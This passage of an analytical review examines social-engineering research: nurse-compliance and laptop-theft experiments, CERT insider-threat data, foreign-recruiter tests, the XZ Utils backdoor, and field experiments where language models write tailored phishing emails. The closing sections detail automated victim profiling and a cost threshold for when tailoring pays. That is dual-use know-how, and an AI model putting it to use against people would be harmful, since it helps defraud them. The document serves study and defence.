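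According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, the nurses who complied later explained that doctors often gave orders by telephone, although the rules forbade it, and became very annoyed when nurses did not obey. About half of them had noticed the overdose but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, and the rest had not noticed it. The same remedy may not work for both groups. A clearer label might have helped the nurses who missed the overdose, but those who noticed it needed permission to doubt the caller.

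In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with changes, and only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. (The figure comes from the same revision cards, so it deserves some caution.) This time the nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues. The caller also used the name of a real doctor they knew. This kind of fraud usually relies on a trusted person's name, which makes the drop in compliance more notable.

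Because Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, the comparison can't show which change mattered most. A teaching article from JoVE, a publisher of science videos, emphasizes the chance to consult others. Knowledge of the drug could have been enough, since a nurse who knows the safe dose has a reason to refuse no matter who is calling. Hospital culture may also have changed in the eleven years between the studies. For a clerk asked to change a supplier's bank details, the nearest equivalents would be knowing what a normal change looks like and having a colleague to ask. Recognizing a normal change is harder than recognizing a safe dose, because an account number can't be too large or too small.

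### Predictions and admissions

People greatly underestimate how readily they will comply. When Hofling's team described the situation to another 33 nurses, 31 said they would refuse. Bullée found the same thing in a survey of Dutch academics, which he summarised for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Only 3% said they would give a stranger their office key, and none said they would install the software. In the experiments, 59% of unwarned staff handed over their key and 40% installed the software.

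People are also reluctant to admit afterwards that they were fooled. Jagatic and colleagues opened an anonymous online forum after their experiment, and it collected 440 posts in three days. No commenter admitted being fooled, though several spoke on behalf of friends who had been. The researchers concluded that victims may leave many successful attacks unreported. An accounts clerk who has lost an employer's money has much stronger reasons to keep quiet than a student who fell for a harmless test. Employers also learn little by asking staff whether they would fall for a fraudulent request.

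### Caretakers and cleaners who open doors

In most of these tests, the person deceived gave up something of their own. Tests by Trajce Dimkov, also at the University of Twente, came closer to good-faith relay because the person deceived sometimes controlled access to someone else's property.

Dimkov lent 30 laptops to randomly selected university staff. As IamExpat's *How secure is your security?* reports, he asked them to keep the laptops chained to their desks, lock their doors when they went out and set a password. He then asked students to steal the laptops. According to *Stealing for science* (2012), 30 of their 60 attempts succeeded.

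Some staff had forgotten to lock the door. Some students posed as technicians. Others got a cleaner or caretaker to open the door by making up a story. Several said they had left their own laptop in their supervisor's office and urgently needed it to finish an assignment. Dimkov's explanation is that people like to be helpful.

A caretaker who believed this story had no reason to suspect anything improper, since students do leave things in offices and opening doors is part of a caretaker's job. The member of staff who had locked the door had done what Dimkov asked and never met the thief, but the lock's protection also depended on the judgement of everyone else who had a key. The caretaker could have checked the story independently by ringing the supervisor on a number from the university directory.

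The 50% success rate includes thefts through unlocked doors and by students posing as technicians, so it doesn't measure how often good-faith relay works. With 60 attempts on 30 laptops, the students must have tried to take some of them more than once. Real thieves can also try again, and a caretaker who turns one away may not be on duty the next day.

*Laptop theft* (Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel, 2010) compared tests of this kind with records of real thefts at two universities. Dimkov's *Alignment of Organizational Security Policies* reports that the records covered two years and that the comparison drew on more than 30 simulated thefts. The records are valuable because real thieves, unlike the student testers, did not have to be considerate. *Laptop theft* concluded that cameras and access control played a limited role and that employees' security awareness mattered most. The evidence for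 the effect of awareness is still weaker than in Bullée's experiment with keys, where the researchers decided at random who would receive a warning.

### What professional testers report

Companies also pay professionals to deceive their staff. The results these testers publish are harder to draw conclusions from than academic experiments, because a firm that sells tests can choose which stories to tell and benefits from telling alarming ones.

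Rapid7 (2023), a security company, describes how its tester got into a pharmaceutical firm's building by walking in behind an employee. He moved between floors the same way, without a badge, and reached an empty conference room where he could connect a laptop to the network. Each employee who let him through probably assumed that he belonged there, and each door he got through would have made the next employee more likely to assume it. This method does not work in stricter buildings. Data Center Knowledge's *Bugs in the data center* describes a job for another testing firm, NetSPI, at a site with retina scanners, entrances that shut one door before opening the next, and only two employees and a guard. The team could not follow someone in, and any stranger would have stood out.

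Fordham University (2019), citing a ZDNet report, says that testers used spear phishing against almost 50 British universities and reached valuable data at every one in under two hours. The testers were working for the Higher Education Policy Institute and Jisc, a not-for-profit that provides digital services to universities.

A success rate of 100% for organisations is compatible with a very low rate for individuals, because the attacker needs only one person. If *p* is the chance that any one recipient is fooled and *n* is the number of recipients, and if each decides independently, then

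chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker who writes to 1,000 colleagues has about an 84% chance of gaining at least one account at the field rate of one in 542. Ten recipients give about the same chance at the 16% rate for strangers at Indiana. These figures assume that recipients decide independently, but in practice one who raises the alarm can protect the rest. Even so, an employer whose staff resist 99% of false messages may be easy to break into.

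### Ethics and the limits of university samples

Asking people for permission to deceive them would spoil the test, so Jagatic and colleagues obtained a waiver of consent from their university's ethics committee and explained the experiment to everyone afterwards. They received 30 complaints from 1,731 participants, and seven people asked to be removed from the study. Some critics were furious and wanted the researchers fired or prosecuted.

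Those 1,731 participants included 810 people whose only role was to have their names forged. Some of them heard from puzzled friends and thought their computers had a virus. Any test that exploits a real relationship has this problem, because it uses a third person as well as the tester and the person being tested. At work the damage may last longer. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010), in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, warn that careless tests can upset employees, invade their privacy and damage their trust in the organisation, and they propose ways of testing that reduce the effect on staff. Archibald and Renaud (2019), in *Refining the PoinTER human firewall pentesting*, go further, using a list of ethical principles to rule out some techniques.

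Researchers can't threaten someone's job, spend months winning their affection or actually take their money, as criminals do, so the tests probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve. But researchers often have the organisation's cooperation, and the people they deceive may have less to lose, which could make the tests overstate it. Handing over an office key for a few minutes is a smaller step than sending a supplier's payment to a new bank.

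Universities are also unusual workplaces. Dimkov and colleagues point out that hundreds of outsiders walk through them every day, so a stranger in the corridor doesn't arouse suspicion. The people tested were unusual too. The Indiana recipients were students, most of whom had presumably never approved payments. Bullée and colleagues left professors, secretaries and support staff out of the phone experiment to avoid disrupting the university's work. But secretaries and support staff deal with other people's requests all day, so they may be better at spotting a false one, or more used to saying yes.

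## Insider-threat studies and cases of people enlisted without knowing it

Dimkov's student testers had a few minutes to win over a caretaker, but a spy or a fraudster may have two years and can offer a salary, a friendship or a love affair. Most of the evidence on such long deceptions comes from files that researchers and prosecutors compiled afterwards.

### How CERT collected its cases

CERT, a division of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, collects cases in which insiders harmed their organisations. Its definition of an unintentional insider also includes former employees, contractors and business partners. The researchers later added that the person must cause the harm unwittingly, but their example of harm without malice is a guard who knowingly skips badge checks and so lets in an arsonist. The category therefore includes people who break a rule on purpose,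 as long as they mean no harm.

Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits* (2014), gathered 28 cases in which an outsider deceived an insider. They found all the cases online, 25 of them through news articles, and only three had more than one source. They included attacks on an organisation's customers, though they accepted that customers are not strictly insiders.

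A few months later, the CERT Insider Threat Team's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014) drew on a larger collection of 110 unintentional cases, 44 of which began with phishing or other social engineering. The team divided these 44 by how many rounds of deception the attacker needed.

In a single-stage attack, the attacker researches possible victims, prepares a deception, sends it, captures whatever a victim gives away, and uses it to do harm. In one such case, hackers posing as a healthcare provider's IT department got a doctor's login, which may have let them read patients' records.

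In a multi-stage attack, the attacker uses what the first victim gave away to plan a second deception, usually of someone with more authority. Political hackers who phished staff at an online publication, for example, wrote to other employees posing as the colleagues they had already fooled, and eventually got the password for the publication's Twitter account. In another case, thieves recorded the password a company used with its wire-transfer agency and ordered a payment abroad. The agency emailed the company to confirm the transfer, and the company called to cancel it, but the money had already gone.

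Only 15 of the 44 cases were single-stage. Attackers used malicious software in 23 cases, 19 of them multi-stage, and relied on stolen credentials in the other 21. The team writes that most of the stolen-credential cases were single-stage, but subtracting the four single-stage malware cases from the 15 leaves only 11 of 21.

The team concluded that multi-stage attacks are the norm. Its sample comes largely from the news, so this may only mean that journalists hear about the attacks that got far. They rarely report on an attacker who obtains one password, finds nothing worth stealing and leaves.

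### Why people fell for it, as far as the files show

Greitzer and colleagues looked for contributing factors in the victims' backgrounds, organisations and states of mind. The cases included almost no information about background. The researchers had to infer some victims' sex from the description, and they assumed that software developers were probably in their twenties or thirties. Earlier studies of age, sex and phishing had conflicting results.

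Most reports had too little detail to show whether the victim had broken an organisation's policy. The researchers suggest that newsrooms may be more exposed because they value speed highly. A few details hint that the victims' state of mind played a part. One victim answered a message late at night, when tired. Another knew that phishing emails were already arriving, which may have made him more willing to accept what looked like an offer of protection.

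One government body had trained its staff extensively after an earlier attack, but some still fell for a convincing email about staff benefits. The attackers took lists of visitors according to the paper's text, but a few megabytes of encrypted data according to its case summary. This discrepancy suggests how rough the source material was.

All of these causes are plausible, but none is backed by a comparison. To find out whether tiredness matters, researchers would need to know how many tired people received a similar message and deleted it. The CERT team says that by "contributing factor" it means only a potential one, because its research has generally not shown causes. Greitzer and colleagues say that case studies cannot support general conclusions, and offer theirs as a source of hypotheses to test in experiments.

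Greitzer and colleagues also sketched a model of how an insider grows more convinced that an outsider is genuine. Someone who wants to be helpful, or wants what the outsider seems to offer, gives more weight to signs that the outsider is genuine. Acting on that belief commits them to it and makes contrary signs easier to dismiss. The researchers did not fit the model to any data. It seems to describe a deception that lasts for weeks better than it describes a single careless click.

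### Malicious insiders with outside help

The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) draws on CERT's files and covers roughly 1,100 people in the United States who committed fraud or sabotage, stole intellectual property or misused systems. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them (14.0%), and 238 (21.3%) colluded with at least one outsider. CERT could not tell whether another 123 had colluded with anyone.

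The cases behind the 14.0% figure came mostly from federal criminal courts, and CERT excluded any that were dismissed or settled. A clerk who believes a false invoice is real has usually committed no crime, so they would not appear in this data. The phrase "recruited or induced" also covers bribery as well as deception. The figure is therefore not the share of insider incidents in which an outsider manipulated somebody.

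For the same reason, comparing the 14.0% for malicious cases with the 40% for unintentional cases (44 of 110) doesn't show that outsiders are more often behind innocent mistakes than crimes. CERT took the malicious cases mainly from court records and the unintentional ones largely from the news, and these sources leave out different things.

The data on malicious insiders shows that an outsider's involvement need not begin with recruitment. Even if all 157 recruits colluded with an outsider, there were at least 81 others, a third of all colluders, for whom CERT recorded no recruitment. Some of them presumably looked for a partner themselves.

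*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) is a smaller study but gives more detail about what happened before the arrests. It examined 83 people convicted of crimes connected with taking material from the US Department of Defense. The researchers argue that people rarely join an organisation intending to harm it, so there is usually a period when a colleague might notice a change. In 32 cases somebody noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and nearly a quarter of the offenders told someone other than a handler or accomplice what they were doing.

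### Who reports a foreign recruiter

Court files start with people who accepted a recruiter's approach. In 2020, behavioural psychologists at MITRE, a US not-for-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, studied the approach itself. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes how they chose 300 employees at random from a medium-sized company in the Washington area and sent each of them three LinkedIn messages from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. They modelled the messages on ones that foreign adversaries had used, and each went clearly further than the last.

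The psychologists then invited the employees, whether or not they had reported the messages, to an hour-long security interview with open questions and a 109-item questionnaire. They put the reporting rate at "no more than 39%". A later MITRE paper, *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff, 2024), gives 35% for the same experiment. On either figure, most employees told nobody in security about an approach that Caputo and colleagues call unambiguous.

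MITRE has published much less about why some staff don't report. It tested the usual explanations: that staff dislike the reporting system, worry about anonymity, fear retaliation or have low expectations of how security will handle a report. It found statistically significant differences between reporters and non-reporters in attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but its public summary doesn't describe them or show which explanations the results supported. MITRE's *Media & Publications* says its insider-threat team keeps most of its research private, partly to avoid helping adversaries. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check the most useful part of the study.

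Massey (2023), MITRE's director of enterprise risk management, reported that 57 MITRE employees received the same email from a foreign talent recruitment programme over fifteen days in March 2022. The sender claimed to represent a consulting company. Fifty of the recipients held a Secret or Top Secret clearance, and at least 25 specialised in artificial intelligence. Three of the 57 reported the email, or about 5% (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 15%). Those who had not reported it said, among other things, that they had deleted it, ignored it or never seen it.

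These answers are less sinister than fear of retaliation. Caputo and colleagues borrow an account of bystanders from the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which a person has to notice an event, interpret it as a problem, accept responsibility, decide what to do and then do it. Employees who never saw the email did not complete the first step. Those who deleted it may have recognised it as a problem and felt that deleting it dealt with the matter, as it did for them personally. Some employees may also have said they never saw the email because that was a convenient answer to give their employer's security department.

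Reporting a colleague seems to be harder still. Caputo and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies, in which people doing classified work under-reported suspicious behaviour by supervisors and coworkers even though reporting was mandatory. "The pull to do nothing would be strong", a study by Carleton University researchers, found that programmes that depend on staff reporting their coworkers can have limited effect, according to WaterISAC's *In-Depth Research Report Examines the Barriers for Insider Threat Reporting* (2024).

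An employee who doesn't report an approach hasn't necessarily been recruited, so the MITRE rate shouldn't be used to estimate how many employees would have betrayed anything. How much a failure to report harms the organisation depends on how the recruiter works. Three reports were enough to reveal a campaign that reached 57 people. But if a recruiter approaches only one well-chosen person, and that person behaves like the employees in the experiment, there is at least a 61% chance that security will hear nothing.

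### False flags and false clients

In false-flag recruitment, a spy pretends to work for a country, company or cause that the insider is willing to help. The insider may know that they are passing on secrets but be wrong about who receives them.

Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, described in his memoir *Man Without a Face* how one of his agents courted a woman who worked at NATO's military headquarters and told her he was a Danish intelligence officer. Denmark belonged to NATO, so she could think of her help as staying within the alliance. When she wanted to confess, Wolf's service supplied a fake priest. Wolf had reasons to embellish this story, but its logic is sound. The woman knew from the start that she was breaking the rules, so she could hardly ask the Danes whether the officer was genuine without admitting what she had done.

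The modern version usually involves a client instead of an ally. In 2020 Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean also known as Dickson Yeo, pleaded guilty in Washington to acting as an illegal agent of China. He had advertised jobs at a fake consultancy and received more than 400 CVs, most of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances. He then paid Americans to write reports that he said were for clients in Asia. The reports went to Chinese intelligence. His writers included an army officer at the Pentagon and a State Department employee.

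These people knew that a near-stranger was paying them for reports that drew on their expertise, but apparently not that the client was a foreign government. However, Yeo said the State Department employee feared losing his pension if the work was discovered, so the employee understood early on that his employer would object. He sounds closer to witting than unwitting, in the terms IC3 uses for money mules. Yeo had given his consultancy the name of a real American firm, much as Rimasauskas did with Quanta, and a call to that firm would probably have exposed Yeo.

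An industry commentator in Security Magazine writes that some attackers now spend weeks or months building credibility, with several rounds of interviews, so that the victim feels they have a legitimate professional relationship by the time the attackers ask for anything sensitive. This is opinion, not data, but it fits Yeo's method, since the first report he asked for did not need to contain any secrets.

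Many people are approached, but it is unknown how many approaches succeed. The University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause of serious security breaches* cites MI5, Britain's domestic security service, as saying that fake recruiters working for the Chinese government had contacted more than 20,000 people in the UK on LinkedIn. *Covert Connections*, from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, deliberately omits the number of suspicious consulting offers under federal investigation.

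In 2026 recruiters have had more people to approach. ClearanceJobs' *Cleared and Looking for a Job* (2026) reports that more than 200,000 US federal workers had left their jobs by early in the year, with the largest share of the cuts at the Pentagon, and that foreign adversaries were using fake consulting firms and job offers to reach them. Someone who has just lost a government job hopes for a message from a consultancy and no longer has a workplace security office to ask about it.

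### David Slater's correspondent

David Slater, a retired army lieutenant colonel, worked as a civilian for the US Air Force at Strategic Command in Nebraska and held a Top Secret clearance. In early 2022, while attending classified briefings on Russia's war in Ukraine, he was exchanging messages on a foreign dating site with someone who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. Prosecutors said the person repeatedly asked him for sensitive information and called him her "secret informant love". He supplied details about military targets and Russian capabilities, and in July 2025 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose national defence information.

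Slater may have been deceived about nearly everything about his correspondent, including her sex, her country and her feelings. Prosecutors did not publicly identify her. But he knew that the information was classified, because he had been trained to handle it and had signed an agreement not to disclose it. He also knew that he should not share it on a dating site. He could have recognised the problem when she first asked about his work.

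The main difference between Slater and the account manager who forwards false bank details is that the account manager would have acted properly if the attacker's story had been true. Slater would still have committed the crime if his correspondent had been who she said she was. CERT's definition of an unintentional insider would exclude him if sharing secrets on purpose counts as malicious intent, but his correspondent's techniques look much like those used on innocent people.

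### How a stranger came to share control of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression program that most versions of the Linux operating system include. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it more or less alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him improvements, which were mostly useful.

In the spring of 2022, other accounts complained on the XZ project's public mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a larger role. By early 2023 Jia Tan could publish releases. In February and March 2024, whoever was using that name published two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on certain Linux machines that accept remote logins.

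Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor at the end of March because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then several Linux distributions had included the new versions in their test or fast-moving editions. The distributions had passed on the attacker's code in good faith, because they normally accepted what the XZ project released.

Collin knew that he was giving power to someone he had never met, which is ordinary in open-source software. He didn't know that this person meant harm, and it is hard to say when he could have known. The early contributions were real work, and checking them more carefully would have confirmed that they were good. The complaints were a better clue, because the accounts that made them had little or no other history and disappeared once Jia Tan had a larger role. Most people who have studied the case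 believe that the same attacker controlled these accounts, though nobody has proved it or publicly identified Jia Tan.

This clue is much easier to see in hindsight. Overworked maintainers get rude messages from real users too, and an exhausted maintainer who is told by several people that he is letting them down has good reason to welcome the one person who offers to help. Collin also had no simple way to check independently who Jia Tan was. Volunteers don't need to have an employer he could call, and a reference from another project could have come from another invented person.

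### The Clorox help desk

Collin's attacker spent more than two years earning trust, but Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household products, says the people who broke into its network in August 2023 needed only phone calls.

Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its IT help desk, in a California court in July 2025. It alleged that a caller posing as an employee asked for a new password, and that Cognizant's agents provided one without checking who he was. The agents also allegedly reset the second login step, which is meant to stop someone who has only a password, and then did the same for another employee, who worked in IT security. Clorox quotes recordings of the calls and puts its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to manage its cybersecurity.

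The caller impersonated an employee, and the help desk gave him a valid password, which was all he needed to get into Clorox's systems. No one at Clorox had to believe anything false. The help desk agents presumably thought they were helping an employee who couldn't log in, as they routinely did. Hofling's nurses were in a similar position, since they were used to taking orders by telephone.

If Clorox's account is right, the agents could have discovered the deception at the start of the first call by following procedure and asking the caller to prove who he was. That would have taken no talent for spotting lies, so the case is better evidence about help-desk identity rules than about gullibility. But the account comes from one party to a lawsuit. Clorox has an interest in making the deception look crude and Cognizant's failure look egregious, while Cognizant has an interest in blaming the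 damage on weaknesses elsewhere in Clorox's security.

### Laptops for North Korean workers

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies to earn money for its government. The workers use stolen or borrowed identities, and an American employer usually mails a laptop to what it thinks is the new employee's home. Someone in the United States has to receive the laptop and keep it connected so that the worker appears to be in the country.

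Christina Chapman did this from her house in Arizona. She said a stranger had contacted her in 2020 and asked her to be the American face of a company that found work for overseas IT staff. The scheme placed workers at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. When federal agents searched the house in October 2023, they found more than 90 laptops. She pleaded guilty in February 2025, and a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison that July.

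A person could accept such an offer innocently, because receiving equipment for a foreign firm's staff is not obviously criminal. Chapman may not have known at first, or perhaps ever, that the workers were North Korean. But laptops and wages kept arriving at her house in the names of people who did not live there, and during the scheme she wrote to her contacts that she could go to federal prison for falsifying documents. By then she knew she was helping to deceive the employers. Her crimes were fraud, identity theft and money laundering, so whether she also knew the workers' nationality made little legal difference.

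Some other hosts have an even weaker claim to innocence. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three American men who had lent their identities to overseas IT workers and kept the employers' laptops at home. Two of them had also taken drug tests in the workers' place, so they must have known that the employers didn't know whom they had hired.

The employers were the ones who acted in good faith. They gave a stranger a salary and access to their systems because they believed he was the American on the application. Their best chance to find out that he wasn't was before they hired him, or when the address for the laptop didn't match the one on his identity documents.

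### Deception as a legal defence

All of these cases became public because something went wrong for the attacker. Freund noticed a half-second delay, Yeo was arrested, and agents searched Chapman's house. When neither the insider nor their employer discovers whom the insider has been helping, there is no case to record. These are the most successful deceptions, so any collection of known cases will make deception look easier to detect than it is.

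Court records also overrepresent helpers like Chapman and underrepresent people who were fooled, because prosecutors generally have to show that a defendant knew something and so tend to charge people who left evidence of knowledge. Nearly every defendant has a reason to claim to have been fooled, though some of these claims are true.

In February 2017 two women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said that men had hired them to play pranks for a video show and that they thought this was another prank. Malaysian prosecutors charged them with murder and argued that they had known what they were doing. In 2019 the prosecutors dropped the case against Aisyah without giving a reason, and accepted a guilty plea from Huong to a lesser charge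 of causing hurt. Both women went home within months, and no court ruled on whether they had believed it was a prank.

The most reliable evidence of what someone believed is usually what they wrote or said before they had a reason to defend themselves. Chapman's message about prison is better evidence than anything she could have said at her sentencing, and Collin's replies on the mailing list show what he thought of Jia Tan in 2022. CERT's researchers worked mainly from news reports and rarely had such evidence.

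## Experiments with AI as the attacker

The attackers that Ho and colleagues studied in 2018 mostly sent generic messages, perhaps because tailoring each one took more time than it was worth. A language model can now do the tailoring for a few cents, and researchers have begun to measure how much this helps attackers.

### Tailored emails to university staff

The best field evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026). The experiment covered 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training. Starting with only an employee's work email address, the researchers' software searched the web, wrote a short profile of the employee, chose a plausible sender and composed an email. The senders were fictional people from outside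 the university with some academic reason to write.

The software found public information about 4,010 employees. The researchers sent AI-tailored emails to 3,310 of them and generic emails to 600. For the other 100, a senior security researcher tailored each email by hand, with five minutes to read up on the person and two minutes to write. The software found no public information about another 3,731 employees, who all received generic emails.

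About 3.9% of people clicked the link in a generic email, with little difference between emails written by a person and those written by a model. The rate was 10.0% for AI-tailored emails and 24.2% for hand-tailored ones. The hand-tailored rate is based on 99 delivered emails, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the rate for AI-tailored emails.

In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, AI tailoring probably a little less than doubled the click rate. They report that it nearly tripled the rate, but most people who received generic emails had no public profile, and more of the emails to the generic groups failed to arrive. Among employees who did have a profile, about 6% clicked on generic emails (3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the group), compared with 10.4% of those whose AI-tailored emails arrived. The 6% is a rough figure because each generic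 group included only about 100 people with a profile.

People with the most public information were the least likely to click on an AI-tailored email. Only 6.3% of them did, barely more than the share who clicked on a generic email, compared with over 12% of people with less information online. Czybik and colleagues think that the models, given more text, paraphrased it and strayed from the concrete facts that make an email convincing. Their measurements give this only weak support, since typically 17% of the words in a profile reached the email for the best-documented people and 18% for everyone else. Alternatively, people with a large public presence may get more unsolicited mail and be quicker to delete it.

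Two features of the experiment probably lowered all the click rates. The university warned its staff about the exercise a week before it began, and the researchers used small open models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these models did. The university also let the emails past its spam filter, which might have raised the rates, but in a test the filter flagged only one of 3,949 such emails.

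This experiment measured what an attacker gains by knowing about the recipient, not by impersonating someone the recipient trusts. No participant received a message from someone they knew.

### When tailoring pays

The 4,010 profiles and emails cost about $120, or roughly three cents each. Most of the money went to computer time.

| Email | Clicks | Cost of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 39 | none |
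| AI-tailored | 100 | $30 |
| Hand-tailored | 242 | 117 hours, or about $2,300 at an assumed $20 an hour |

AI tailoring therefore produces 61 extra clicks for $30, or about 49 cents each. Compared with the fairer generic rate of 6%, it produces about 45 extra clicks at 67 cents each.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has argued that a rational attacker goes after someone only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, likewise describe targeting as a choice that weighs the cost of tailoring against its expected return. For an attacker deciding whether to tailor an email, Herley's condition becomes:

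increase in click rate × chance that a click leads to a theft × amount stolen > cost of tailoring

With the Braunschweig figures, AI tailoring pays if 0.061 × chance × amount is more than $0.03, which means that the average click has to be worth more than 49 cents. Nobody knows the chance that a click leads to a theft. Suppose, for illustration, that it is one in 1,000:

- AI tailoring pays for any target from whom the thief could expect to take more than about $490.
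- Without AI, hand tailoring would pay only above about $11,500.
- Once AI is available, paying a person to do the job better is worthwhile only above about $16,000.

If one click in 100 led to a theft, all three thresholds would be ten times lower. Under either assumption, the targets newly worth a tailored message are those of middling value, such as small firms, clubs and private individuals with some savings. The median loss in the successful thefts that Simpson and Moore analysed was $35,000, so if one click in 1,000 leads to a theft, the typical BEC victim was already worth a human attacker's time.

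This calculation leaves out the work that follows a click. The attacker still has to obtain a password, get past any second login step, find a payment worth diverting, persuade somebody to send it and move the money before the bank recalls it. Some of those steps need people and bank accounts, and cheaper emails don't reduce that cost. An attacker with more clicks than they can follow up gains nothing from the extra ones. The Braunschweig experiment stopped at the click, when the employee saw a page of advice about phishing.

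### Why another experiment got 54%

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people recruited around universities. Of those who received an email that an AI had researched and written on its own, 54% clicked the link. The click rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, 56% for AI emails with some human editing, and 12% for an ordinary phishing email.

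Each group had only about 25 people. The gap between 54% and 12% is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment could have missed a difference of 25 percentage points between the AI and the experts, in either direction. The comparison with the experts was also uneven, because they wrote one email for their whole group, inviting students from any subject to apply for research work, while the AI tailored each email to the recipient's interests. In Braunschweig, a human who tailored every email did more than twice as well as the AI.

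The two experiments differed in several ways that would have raised Heiding's figures. Heiding's recruits had signed up for a study, expected targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers their university and field. Those details made them easy to look up, and the software found accurate and useful information about 88% of them. Heiding and colleagues also used some of the leading models of 2024.

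Comparing the experiments' other groups helps show how much of the gap comes from the setting. Heiding's recruits clicked on ordinary phishing emails about three times as often as the Braunschweig staff (12% against 3.9%), and on emails by human experts about twice as often (54% against 24%). If the setting doubled or tripled all click rates, the AI's 10% in Braunschweig would become 20% or 30%. The rest of the gap could come from better models, offers that students particularly wanted, or luck in a small sample. The Braunschweig rate is the better guide for offices that train their staff, although an attacker today would have much stronger models than either team used.

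Heiding and colleagues estimate that an automated email costs about four cents. Doing the same research and writing by hand took them 34 minutes for each target. In the journal version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) estimate that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Profit depends on what happens after a recipient clicks, which the experiment didn't observe.

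### An email from the boss

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, tested something closer to the way attackers exploit working relationships. They helped a large American university send simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees, including student workers. Every email seemed to come from inside the university, as it would after an account takeover. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote a version of every message from the same instructions.

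| Apparent sender and subject | Clicked (AI) | Clicked (human) | Entered data (AI) | Entered data (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, about professional development | 21.3% | 21.7% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| A university office, about a solar eclipse | 10.3% | 6.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| An employee the recipient didn't know, about a job | 4.8% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

Whether the AI or the human had written the email made little difference. The AI did significantly better with the eclipse message, but clicks and data entry did not differ reliably for the other two. The researchers had lightly edited the human's drafts to match the AI's in urgency and amount of personal detail, which probably narrowed any gap.

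People were four to five times as likely to click when the email appeared to come from their supervisor as when it appeared to come from an unknown employee, and about ten times as likely to enter data. Half of those who clicked on the supervisor's email then entered data, compared with less than a quarter of those who clicked on the unknown employee's. Some of the difference may be due to the emails' subjects, because fake job offers were the most common kind of phishing at this university and staff had more practice at recognising them.

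The AI in this attack wrote a fluent but generic template that did not imitate any particular supervisor's writing. The trust came from the supervisor's name, and an attacker could have found out who supervised whom from the university's public directory. Jagatic and colleagues found a similar advantage for using a friend's name in 2005, long before language models could write convincing emails.

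Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.77 to the statement that the internal address had influenced their decision to trust the email, and 3.43 to a similar statement about the email's urgency. All but one said they had checked the email in some way, often by looking at the address or for spelling mistakes. These checks don't work against an attacker who writes from a hijacked account with a language model. Some respondents had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier the same day. Such coincidences are bound to occur in a mailing to thousands of people, but an attacker who has read the mailbox can deliberately choose a topic that the recipient has recently discussed.

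### Mentioning a coworker

Francia and colleagues tested how much workplace detail an AI needs to make a message credible. They asked 180 American workers for their job title, their duties, a coworker's first name and a project they shared with that coworker. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each worker, using anywhere from a little to all of this information, and the worker rated them.

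With the least information, workers said they would open the link in 31.9% of the emails, and with the most, in 43.0%. They found emails most convincing when a named person mentioned the real coworker, and said they would open the link in 47.3% of those. The workers knew every message was simulated phishing and were only stating what they would do, so the differences between messages are more informative than the percentages, which don't predict behaviour.

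The coworker's name seems to explain much of the success of the 300 emails that mentioned a coworker in this way. All 300 came from the group with the most information, so the details about shared projects might also have helped, but workers said they would open the link in only about 12 of that group's 58 other emails, or 21%. The evidence is weak because the model decided which emails would mention the coworker, and the two kinds may have differed in other ways.

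Workers were suspicious of emails that mentioned duties they didn't have or departments that didn't exist, and about a third of their comments on personal details were negative. The communication channel was an even stronger warning sign: 58 of 62 comments on it were negative. One worker would have looked for a document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking on a link in an email. An attacker who tailors emails from public sources risks getting facts wrong, while a generic email contains few facts. Herley's condition should include this risk as a lower chance of success. An attacker inside a real mailbox mostly avoids the risk because the details there are correct.

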